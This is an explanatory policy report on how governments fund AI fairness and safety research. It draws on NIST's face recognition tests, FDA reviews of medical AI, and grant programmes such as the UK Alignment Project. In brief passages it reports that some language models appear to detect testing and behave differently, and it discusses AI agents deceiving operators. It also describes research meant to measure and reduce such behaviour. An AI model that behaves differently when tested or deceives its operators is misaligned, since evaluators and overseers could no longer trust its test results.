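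The uncertainty continued in 2026. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that in July members of Congress questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details. A proposed rule would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money, which would make fairness research depend even more on who is in office.

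Kratsios told the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion he promised for AI will come out of the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. It is for awards, datasets and facilities that support using AI in science, not for checking whether AI is safe or fair.

For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 54.5%, to $4 billion, according to Granted AI. That implies a current budget of about $8.8 billion, the amount the Senate's spending bill would provide. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, also lists $1.1 billion for NIST.

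At 2% of $800 million, fairness research would get about $16 million a year from the NSF. That would drop to about $7 million if AI funding fell in line with the administration's request and fairness kept its share. The Senate's figure would avoid a cut of that size, but the NSF still wouldn't have to spend any of the money on fairness.

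## Face recognition and medical devices: two case histories of research for regulators

Two American programmes have run long enough for outsiders to trace who used their research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, tests face recognition software but has no power over the companies that sell it or the police who use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studies how to test medical software and decides whether companies may sell it.

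### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software declares a match. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

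Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photos the developers never see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules. NIST supplies no training photos, and the software may not contact a server or adapt to the test data. A developer could learn about the hidden photos by submitting many slightly different versions and comparing the scores, so NIST accepts only one submission from each developer every four months. NIST publishes each algorithm's error rates under the developer's name.

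The tests are free and open to developers worldwide. Grother (2026) adds in the slides *Face Recognition* that the tests are neither a certification nor a procurement exercise. A bad result has no legal consequence in itself.

The photos would be the hardest part of NIST's face recognition test for outsiders to reproduce. NIST got them from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, which had collected them for visas, border checks and arrests. These agencies also use face recognition, so the test had likely users from the start.

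### What the 2019 study found

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The records included each person's age, sex and either race or country of birth.

False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. In good-quality photos from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. The false positive rate for women was two to five times the rate for men. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, but the study did not investigate causes.

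Earlier academic work had often overlooked these gaps because researchers adjusted the threshold for each group until the false positive rate reached a chosen level, then compared how many matches the software missed. Most real systems use one threshold for everyone, so Grother and colleagues held the threshold fixed and reported both kinds of error for each group.

A hundredfold gap would matter if, for example, a shop compared each customer with a watch list of 1,000 banned people. If the chance of a false match were 1 in 100,000 per comparison, an innocent customer would have about a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. If it were 1 in 1,000, the customer's chance of setting off an alarm would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This assumes that the software makes 1,000 separate comparisons and that the people on the list resemble the customer in age, sex and origin. Some search software works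 differently, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that only a separate test can measure its group differences.

Grother and colleagues found a few algorithms with no detectable demographic gap in false positives when searching a database, including ones from Idemia and NEC. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* used this result to dispute claims that the technology is inherently biased. That is a fair reading of the results for the best search algorithms, but it does not extend to the other algorithms that local police may use.

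### Whether the gaps narrowed

Face recognition has become much more accurate. The most useful recent analysis is the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. At the end of March 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed one true match in 500, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest test of database searches, though this is the company's own account of its performance.

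The gaps between groups have been harder to reduce. In NIST's data from March 2025, the top one-to-one system wrongly matched West African women over 65 in about 1 in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about 1 in 15,000. Across the ten best systems, the false positive rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Gaps can also still be large in searches. In one example from Grother's slides of June 2026, the false alarm rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

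These ratios may exaggerate the problem in some cases. FAS points out that the narrowest groups have the least data, and that dividing one noisy estimate by another gives a noisier result. A wrong name on a visa record can make a correct match look like a false positive, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told FAS that in practice the company sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups. He has an interest in reporting a low number, but NIST's photos may also differ from his customers'.

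FAS checked whether companies' gaps by region, sex and age grew or shrank with each release. It covered the eight companies that had a system among the 20 best and had submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing (ROC) reduced all three gaps, SenseTime's grew, and the other companies had mixed results. FAS used correlations, which measure how steadily a gap changed but not by how much.

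Three of eight leading companies made consistent progress under the same public test. Public testing can't be the whole explanation, because the other five were tested too and didn't make the same progress. There is also no comparison group of similar companies that stayed out of the tests.

The best evidence that testing helped is the same chief scientist's statement that his company learned of particular racial gaps from NIST's results and then acted on them. Companies also advertise good results. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports Idemia's claim to be more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors, which it presumably publicized because it thinks some customers care about fairness.

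NIST was cautious about its own influence. Since 2017 it had been giving results by demographic group to developers of one-to-one software, and Grother and colleagues wrote that this might have led to improvements "in some cases". They thought developers' main incentive was still to reduce false negatives overall, and they planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates across groups.

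### Who used the results

The clearest legal use of the small NIST team's measurements is in a 2022 Virginia law on police face recognition. It requires police to use software that NIST has tested, with at least 98% true positives on a relevant set of photos and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

The 2019 study could have helped Virginia's lawmakers avoid a weakness in the law. A true positive rate reflects missed matches, but the largest gaps were in false positives, which can lead police to the wrong person. A police force can also raise its true positive rate by lowering the threshold, which produces more false matches. The requirement of minimal variation could cover false positives, but the law gives no number for "minimal". Grother and colleagues had noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in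 any use of biometrics, and better measurement does not settle that question.

Other states have regulated the use of the software instead of its error rates. FAS reports that Maryland limits police searches to specific serious crimes and requires notice to defence lawyers, while Montana and Utah require warrants. These rules would make sense even if every algorithm were equally accurate for everyone, and FAS doesn't attribute them to NIST's tests.

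NIST's tests are equally hard to credit for the best-known enforcement case, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The system had produced more false positives in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities. According to FAS's summary, the FTC complained that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy, enforced standards for image quality or trained its staff properly. NIST's work made it easier to argue that a careful company would have known to test, but the evidence of harm came from Rite Aid's own shops.

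There is little evidence on whether NIST's results influence government purchases. The Security Industry Association says that key federal programmes use the most accurate technology. Officials may have relied on NIST's results to choose it, but the association's statement does not establish that they did. FAS recommends that procurement rules require suppliers to take part in NIST's tests, because participation is voluntary and some companies stay away.

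### Test photos and security cameras

The main criticism of the tests is that their photos are too good. The 2019 study used no images from the internet or video surveillance. Grother and colleagues mention a critic who said that results from good photos "don't translate to everyday scenarios". They replied that false positives differed between groups even in high-quality images, and that they had included border photos taken in a hurry.

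That reply addresses the charge that the gaps are an artefact, but not the problem of poor photos, such as a detective's blurred picture of a man in a hood. According to FAS, the system that missed one mugshot in 500 missed about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photos with visa photos, and surveillance images can be much worse than kiosk photos. Poor photos can also cause false matches. In one example from Grother's slides, software gave a high similarity score to images of two different people, one 32 by 24 pixels and the other 142 by 142.

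Nobody has a large collection of surveillance photos with reliable names, ages and origins attached, so NIST can't simply add one. FAS suggests building tests closer to real conditions and tools that warn investigators when a photo is too poor to search with. These are good candidates for public money because vendors gain little from discouraging the use of their own software.

A false positive rate is also meaningless for many police searches. Investigators often set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. The software then returns 50 candidates even if the suspect isn't in the database, and a person has to choose among them or reject them all, which people often do badly.

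FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a poor image and steered the witness towards him. A better algorithm might have left him off the list of possible matches, and a rule against using such a poor photo would have prevented the search. NIST's tests were not designed to check how police conduct a line-up.

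### Research inside the FDA

The FDA's device centre has a research arm, the Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories. Its scientists study how to test devices, including AI that reads medical scans, and advise the staff who review companies' applications. A scientist who sees the same flaw in several applications can work on a better test and then recommend it to reviewers. NIST scientists have no comparable role advising police departments.

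One result is a better way to test software that helps doctors read images. The obvious experiment is to have radiologists read a set of scans with and without the software. But radiologists vary in skill and scans vary in difficulty, so the result depends on who and what happened to be in the study. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, every reader examines every case both ways. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the average improvement is

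variance = (reader variance ÷ R) + (case variance ÷ C) + (joint variance ÷ (R × C))

where R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. The joint variance covers particular readers finding particular cases hard.

If the benefit of the software varies between readers with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a study with five readers has a standard error of at least √(16 ÷ 5), or about 1.8 points, however many scans the company collects. A true improvement of 3 points would typically look like chance, because it is less than twice the standard error. With 20 readers, the minimum drops to 0.9 points. A company that tested five radiologists on 50,000 scans would have done better to spend the money on more radiologists and fewer scans.

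University statisticians developed early versions of this analysis in the 1990s. FDA scientists improved the estimates and released free software, iMRMC, to calculate them. In 2012 the FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images recommended this kind of study, and reviewers have accepted such evidence since. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, a program that looks for wrist fractures, based partly on a study in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases.

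Applicants adopted the method because the FDA could ask for it. An applicant who ignored the guidance risked questions and delay, whereas a face recognition company can ignore NIST. However, like NIST's tests on photos, a reader study is artificial. Doctors who know they are in a study may behave differently from doctors at the end of a night shift, and better reading doesn't guarantee that patients live longer.

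### Software that changes after approval

Medical AI can get worse without anyone altering it, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients become older and sicker. The FDA has traditionally done most of its review before a product goes on sale. The reports of harm it receives afterwards are a poor way to notice gradual decline, because a doctor may never learn that a program missed a tumour.

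The FDA funds research on such problems at its Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation, which are based at universities. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, which shares a centre with Stanford, have worked with FDA statisticians on how to monitor programs that predict a patient's risk. This is difficult because doctors act on the predictions, which can change the outcomes. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of becoming seriously ill. Doctors treat them all, and only 10 become ill. The predictions look far too high, although they may have been right about what would have happened without treatment. A monitor that only compares predictions with outcomes could therefore mark a program as inaccurate when its predictions had helped doctors prevent illness.

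Journals have published methods for measuring how medical AI performs in real use, but the FDA has not settled on one. It had already authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices when it asked the public in September 2025 how to measure their performance.

Under the usual rules, a company that wants to make a significant change to a device must submit a new application, which discourages frequent improvements. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. The FDA's guidance for AI, completed in December 2024, asks the company to describe the planned changes, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

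A program can get steadily worse under such a plan if the company compares each update only with the previous version. If each update may be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, then after ten updates the program could be ten points less accurate than the version the FDA approved, even though every update passed its test. Statisticians call this bio-creep, and the company can prevent it by also comparing each update with the original version.

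The FDA's approach to performance across patient groups is less settled. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked companies to report how AI devices perform by sex, age, race and other characteristics. The FDA can be slow to change a test even after a disparity is known, as it was with the pulse oximeter, a much simpler device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. In 2020 doctors at the University of Michigan found that pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Under its guidance at the time, the FDA accepted tests on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. More than four years after the Michigan finding, it published a draft that proposed testing at least 150.

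Staff cuts have made this arrangement less secure. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed many recently hired employees in its device centre, including AI specialists, and within days asked some to come back. The following month the health department announced 3,500 job losses across the FDA. It promised to spare device reviewers, but this is hard to apply to a laboratory whose scientists both do research and advise on reviews. The total doesn't show how many AI scientists left.

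NIST's face recognition tests also have to be kept running. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause in 2025, and NIST's main table of group differences in one-to-one matching dates from March of that year. A test that companies and lawmakers rely on needs maintenance money every year, and funders find that less attractive than a new study.

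### What general-purpose AI lacks

Four conditions helped regulators and others use this research, though neither programme met all of them perfectly:

| Condition | Face recognition | AI that reads scans | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Yes: do two photos show the same person? | Usually: find a named disease or injury | No |
| Data the government holds | Yes, from visas, borders and arrests | Partly; companies and hospitals hold most of it | Mostly not |
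| Agreed measure of error | Yes, but no agreed limit on group gaps | Mostly, though experts may disagree about a diagnosis | Only for some narrow tasks |
| Known user of the results | Agencies that buy it, and Virginia's police | The FDA's own reviewers | In some places, such as the EU |

Language models are harder to test than face recognition systems, mostly because they have no fixed task. A passport gate only checks whether a traveler's face matches the passport photo, so a test can repeat that comparison millions of times. The same language model may write code and advise a depressed teenager. An evaluator can test one of these uses, but can infer little about the others from the result.

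Governments already had millions of labelled faces because they issue visas and make arrests, but they have no similar store of chatbot conversations. AI companies hold those records, and many of the conversations have no correct answer to label.

NIST's arrangement also depends on developers handing over working software that runs without a network connection. A face recognition company can do this easily, but the most capable language models need far more computing power, and their owners have more to lose from a leak. Some language models also appear to detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which face recognition algorithms do not do.

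Watney proposed modeling public benchmarks of AI bias and inaccuracy on NIST's face recognition tests. That could work where an evaluator can write many sealed questions with clear answers, such as whether an AI system gives different advice about medical cases that differ only in the patient's race. The approach is poorly suited to measuring whether an AI agent would deceive its operator, because nobody has a million verified examples of such deception.

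Software with a single purpose is a better candidate, and much fairness research concerns such software. A program that predicts whether a borrower will repay has a fixed task, and the outcome of each loan is eventually known. Hiring is harder because employers disagree about who was the right person for the job. In both fields a government would first have to collect the data, which may cost more than the research itself.

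### The projects that nobody used

NIST's tests and the FDA's reader studies are easy to find because people used them. A method that a regulator commissions but never adopts may leave only a forgotten report, or no record. Successful cases can therefore suggest which conditions help, but they can't show how often research for regulators succeeds. Perhaps dozens of projects had a fixed task, good data and a willing agency, and still produced nothing that regulators used.

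One failure that did leave a record was Software Precertification, a pilot the FDA began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The FDA planned to examine the developer instead of each product. A company that could show good engineering, testing and monitoring would face a lighter review for its software, or in some cases none. This promised to solve the problem that software changes much faster than the FDA can review it.

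The pilot had a known user and plenty of industry support, but in five years it produced lessons about software and no new route to market. The FDA ended it in 2022 after concluding that it could not implement the approach unless Congress changed the law. The agency had also been able to try the approach on only a limited range of products.

Unlike precertification, the plans for approving future changes became part of the FDA's work. Before the FDA completed its guidance on these plans, Congress gave it explicit power to approve them. Congress never gave it similar power for precertification. A lawyer could have identified this lack of authority in 2017 at very little cost, though the FDA may have hoped that a successful pilot would persuade Congress to grant it.

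## Grant programmes for outside researchers, and company co-funding

NIST and the FDA did much of their research with their own scientists. Governments also pay universities, charities and companies for research on AI safety and fairness, usually by inviting proposals and funding the best ones. Few of these programmes give a regulator any say, and several take money from companies that a regulator might have to check.

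| Programme | Who sets the question | Who selects | Size and length of awards | Computing power and models | Regulator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (US, 2019) | NSF, in broad terms | NSF | Up to $1.25 million, 3 years | No special access | None |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US, 2023) | NSF | NSF | Up to about $1.5 million, 3–4 years | No special access | None |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK, 2023) | Government, with two regulators | Government | Up to £130,000, about a year | Depends on project partners | Advises the winners |
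| Horizon Europe bias projects (EU, 2021 call) | European Commission | Outside experts score | About €3 million, 3 years | Depends on project partners | None required |
| Safeguarded AI (UK, 2024) | Programme director | Programme director | £59 million in total | Varies by team | None named |
| Challenge Fund (UK, 2025) | AISI | AISI | £50,000–£200,000 | Some computing, case by case | None named, but AISI may use results |
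| Alignment Project (UK-led, 2025) | AISI | Expert panel, then a selection board | £50,000–£1 million, mostly 6–24 months | Cloud credits | "Regulatory needs" form part of one criterion |

None of these programmes seems to have published an evaluation comparing its grantees with rejected applicants. Their rules can show which designs make regulators more likely to use the results, but not which programme achieved the most.

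### Fairness programmes

In 2019 the NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. The NSF ran the peer review, and Amazon had no role in choosing the winners. Researchers largely picked their own questions. A team at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, studied how to organise ordinary users to test software for bias. A regulator could use that method on a system whose code it cannot inspect, but no agency that enforces discrimination law was the NSF's partner in the programme.

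Amazon had an interest in fairness research. Reuters had reported in 2018 that the company abandoned an experimental hiring program because it marked down women's résumés. In January 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Amazon's face analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in about 31% of photos but made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the test. The new grants could not settle such disputes because they gave nobody the right to examine Amazon's systems.

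Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, criticised the NSF's partnership with Amazon in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). He wanted governments to fund independent research and make companies share data with publicly funded researchers. Data sharing matters more to a regulator than the funding, because Amazon's $10 million was small compared with the NSF's budget, but only Amazon could supply its data.

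The UK's Fairness Innovation Challenge was much smaller and worked much more closely with regulators. The government ran it with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. The four winners in 2024 worked on screening CVs, predicting cardiac arrest, lending by small financial firms, and supporting university students. The two regulators advised them on the law.

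That advice covered legal problems that a purely technical grant can miss. Many fairness tools come from the United States and use American rules such as the four-fifths guideline, which has no standing in British law. Some corrections that adjust results by race or sex could themselves be unlawful in Britain. Researchers who learn about these problems in the first month can design around them.

However, the four winners shared less than £500,000, and neither regulator appears to have adopted any of their methods for enforcement. A regulator that advises a project commits to much less than one that promises to try the result on a real case.

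Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is far larger and slower. The European Commission consults member states, then sets the research topics in work programmes that cover two years or more. Groups from at least three countries usually apply together, and outside experts score the proposals.

A 2021 call for research on gender, race and other biases in AI funded several projects, including FINDHR, which studied software that ranks job applicants. Universities, a recruitment company and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch worked together on the project and produced guidance on designing and auditing such software. Authorities will need similar guidance under the AI Act. But FINDHR finished in 2025, about two years before the postponed high-risk rules take effect, and its team has no guaranteed funding to keep the methods up to date until then.

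### Safety programmes with a technical goal

The NSF asked applicants to its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme to define safety for a particular kind of system and to give mathematical or experimental evidence that the system would stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. It ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly by improving a system's general performance. This rule is a practical answer to the worry that safety research speeds up capabilities, though reviewers still have to judge which proposals it excludes.

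The NSF's partner, the foundation Open Philanthropy, sells no AI products, so it had no commercial reason to avoid awkward results. But it had strong views on which risks matter, and a foundation's funding can steer research towards its priorities just as a company's can.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency modelled on DARPA, took a different approach with Safeguarded AI. Its programme director set out to build AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees. Running an electricity grid is a good example:

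1. Experts write a mathematical model of the grid, including its uncertainties.
2. They also write a specification of what must not happen, such as a blackout in a hospital.
3. An AI system proposes how to run the grid, with a proof that the chance of breaking the specification is below a set limit.
4. A simpler program checks the proof, and nobody uses the plan unless it passes.

A regulator could set the limit and run the checker without having to trust the AI system or its developer. But the proof depends on the model, so if the experts leave out a kind of storm, the plan can pass the check and still fail. It is also hard to see how anyone would write a full specification for a general-purpose chatbot.

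ARIA's original plan for the programme included £18 million for a new organisation to develop the machine-learning part. By late 2025 ARIA had dropped that award and shifted its emphasis to the mathematical tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes teams working on category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) and ways to fit such systems into society.

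A programme director can change the plan like this partway through, whereas a university with a three-year grant will normally finish the project it proposed. But a regulator that had hoped to test the complete system now depends on other people to build the missing part.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project has a smaller budget than Safeguarded AI, but it gets money from companies, foundations and several governments. The UK government announced it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Besides cash, the project offered venture capital for companies working on alignment and up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the field and Transformer's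 own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) set two questions, listed in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions at all. AISI broke these questions down by academic discipline because it hoped to attract economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists who had never worked on alignment.

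The Alignment Project accepted applications from any country. Applicants first submitted short statements of the problem, the deliverables and the budget. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria that a proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its resources were likely to deliver. Institute researchers then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that these researchers could not sit on the final assessment panel, because they might argue for projects they had worked on.

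The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of about 7.5%. The timetable had allowed one week between the deadline and the first results, which is very little time to read 800 proposals in unfamiliar fields.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that the 60 projects came from eight countries. An equal split would give each about £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 of them, so the later contributions probably paid for a large part of the portfolio. (The exact number is uncertain, partly because the totals may include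 computing credits.)

Forty-one proposals reached the final stage but received no funding. This is some evidence that a lack of money had been holding the field back, although some of the proposals may have deserved to fail.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in February that a second round would open in the summer. By August, its web page *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason. A researcher who had spent months revising a rejected proposal for the second round now has no obvious place to submit it, and a university can hardly hire staff when the funding may not return.

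Results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It examines a way to shape a model's behaviour with extra training between the initial training and the final adjustments. OpenAI, one of the Project's backers, had published its own research on the technique in March. It is encouraging that the Project supports outsiders who test methods its own backers are studying.

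Each team must submit a final report on its findings and their impact. AISI will check the report against the agreed outcomes, which can show whether the team delivered what it promised. To learn what the grants changed, AISI would also need to track the finalists it didn't fund.

### How much of the portfolio would help a regulator

The Alignment Project mainly funds research for developers, since both of its questions are about how to prevent dangerous behaviour rather than how an outsider could check for it. Fairness research is eligible only if it also bears on the dangers of misaligned systems. Privacy research was likewise eligible only if linked to AI safety and security.

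Usefulness to regulators played a small part in selection. Under the "actionability" criterion, applicants were meant to consider how their research fitted "industry or regulatory needs", so a project could score well by helping a company even if it helped no regulator. When asked how the programme would make the results practical for regulators, AISI pointed to the same criterion and offered no further measures.

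The project most clearly useful to an outside evaluator concerns models that detect when somebody is testing them. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) says the grant will pay for five researchers to work on it full time for two years. They plan to publish datasets and ways to measure and reduce this awareness, which a regulator needs before it can rely on almost any behavioural test.

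AISI chose three other projects to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and their value to a regulator is less direct:

- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems, and what happens if a system remembers or deliberately forgets earlier events. They hope to give both policymakers and developers tools for governing AI behaviour. A regulator might eventually get a better rule from this, but not a test it could run soon.
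- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language. An inspector could find such a system easier to examine, but only if a developer chose to build products this way.
- Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Developers would use the method first, though a regulator could one day ask for evidence that a training run would produce a safe model.

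One of these four projects gives outsiders something they could use without a developer's help, and another might. Four projects out of 60 are too few to establish the overall share, especially since AISI picked three of them to show variety. Nobody appears to have sorted the full list by who could use the results. One person could probably do that in a week, and ministers would learn more from it than from another announcement of the total.

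The Alignment Project's terms on intellectual property are better for regulators than its choice of topics. Recipients own what they invent, but the Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. If a university team develops a good test and a company buys the rights, the Project should still be able to let a regulator use it. This avoids part of the problem Nelson raised about patents on publicly funded research.

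AISI's smaller schemes are closer to practical use. According to AI Security Institute's *Grants*, research funded by the Challenge Fund could be applied to AISI's tests of real models and its policy advice. The Systemic Safety Grants paid for research on how AI affects hospitals, financial markets and other systems that society depends on. AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 of these grants, worth up to £200,000 each, and C2D3's *AI Safety Institute* says they last 12 months. A bank supervisor or health regulator would recognise these subjects but might not know how to use a theorem about training.

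A simple improvement would be to give some future projects two sponsors, one from AISI and one from a regulator. The sponsor from the regulator could explain what evidence a court would accept and which records the regulator can demand. The Fairness Innovation Challenge shows that British regulators are willing to do this for a group of four projects.

### Faster and more flexible funding

Public grants can be too slow to keep up with AI development. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its winners, although it had planned to decide by November. The Challenge Fund had a shorter timetable of roughly two to three months from application to decision. During either period, a developer may release a new model that makes part of a proposal out of date.

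Kraprayoon's June 2025 memo, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes three ways to speed up American funding for understanding what models can do, securing the hardware they run on, and making AI agents safe.

The first proposal is a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led jointly by DARPA and the NSF. It would use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many federal contracting rules. Companies would contribute computing power and access to their models.

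Another proposal is to make more use of rapid grants. The NSF already has two kinds, RAPID for urgent work and EAGER for exploratory work, which its own staff can approve without outside review. The memo cites a finding that more than 10% of projects under an earlier version of the scheme were tied to transformative results. That finding is promising, but it doesn't show that rapid grants work better than ordinary ones. The same staff might have picked equally good projects through a slower process, and what counts as "transformative" depends on who is judging.

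The third is a fellowship, which would cost about $40 million a year, including grant money. Some fellows would be doctoral students and recent PhDs doing safety and security research. Others would join the government for a fixed term and award rapid grants. Kraprayoon suggests that successful ones could become permanent programme managers, which would help with the shortage of technical staff.

The fellowship could start as a pilot of $5–10 million without a new law. According to the memo, agencies could also move 5–10% of their existing AI research money into these areas. For the NSF, which has roughly $800 million a year for AI, that would be $40–80 million.

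For harder engineering problems with clear milestones, Kraprayoon recommends two other forms of funding. A focused research organisation is a temporary team set up to build one thing. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. Such a commitment could work well for an audit tool, because the government would pay only if the tool worked. But the regulator would have to specify beforehand exactly what the tool must do, which many regulators can't yet do.

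The memo has much less detail on who would use the results. No regulator would help lead the consortium, and none of the memo's priorities concerns fairness. Companies would provide access to their models and in return get government-funded researchers working on their own deployment problems, early access to the results and full rights to use them commercially. A company would happily accept these terms for research that makes its product more reliable, but it has much less reason to accept them for research on how to catch developers making false claims about their training data.

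A regulator would do better to tie the subsidy to wider access. For example, it could require any company that received help with its products to let independent auditors examine the same models. Companies might then refuse to join, but that would at least show whether the government was funding public knowledge or product development.

The White House called for government funding of similar research in July 2025, about six weeks after the memo. That suggests the subject had political support, but it isn't evidence that the memo prompted the call or that the consortium and the fellowship will follow.

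### What companies contribute

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total funding. Microsoft also contributed, but the government's announcement doesn't give the amount. Microsoft and the other newcomers, including an Australian government institute and several private funders, contributed about £6.4 million of the £12 million added since the launch. Anthropic and AWS joined at the start.

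Nvidia has promised much more, but in computing power rather than cash. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that the company will provide $50 million worth a year for five years through British cloud companies. Users will include groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, and the focus is on AI agents. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, $50 million is about £37 million, so each year of Nvidia's computing power is worth more than the Alignment Project's whole first round.

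Nvidia's figure may overstate the cost to Nvidia. If an hour of computing costs a supplier a third of its list price, a gift worth $50 million at list price costs the supplier about $17 million. The gift may also win future customers, because researchers learn to use the donor's equipment. It is still valuable to researchers, since a university would have to pay the full price. But it doesn't include the weights of any closed model, so it is most useful for experiments on models that anyone can download.

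Scale is therefore a good reason to accept company money. Access is in principle a stronger reason, because only a developer can let outsiders study its best models, but most of what companies actually contribute is cash and computing time.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent teams should explore theory and unconventional ideas. This division of labour is sensible for inventing alignment methods, but it leaves out the job most important to a regulator, which is having independent people examine the advanced models.

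OpenAI also says that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could be funded. The timing supports this for the first round, since applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI's contribution became public five months later. However, the published rules let each funder score proposals by its own criteria. AISI wrote those rules before OpenAI joined, and there is no evidence that OpenAI scored any proposals. But the same rules would let a company influence the selection if it joined before the next call went out.

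Some members of the Alignment Project's advisory board have ties to AI companies or grant recipients, which could create conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, who has advised the Project since its launch, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer pointed out. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. The field is small, so a board with no such ties would lack many of the best people. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and it describes the advisers' job as guiding the Project's direction and research focus. The process would be easier to trust if AISI published who stepped aside from which decisions.

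### What sponsorship does to research

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when companies pay for research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of drug and device research. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that a treatment worked. If half of the other studies favoured a treatment, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

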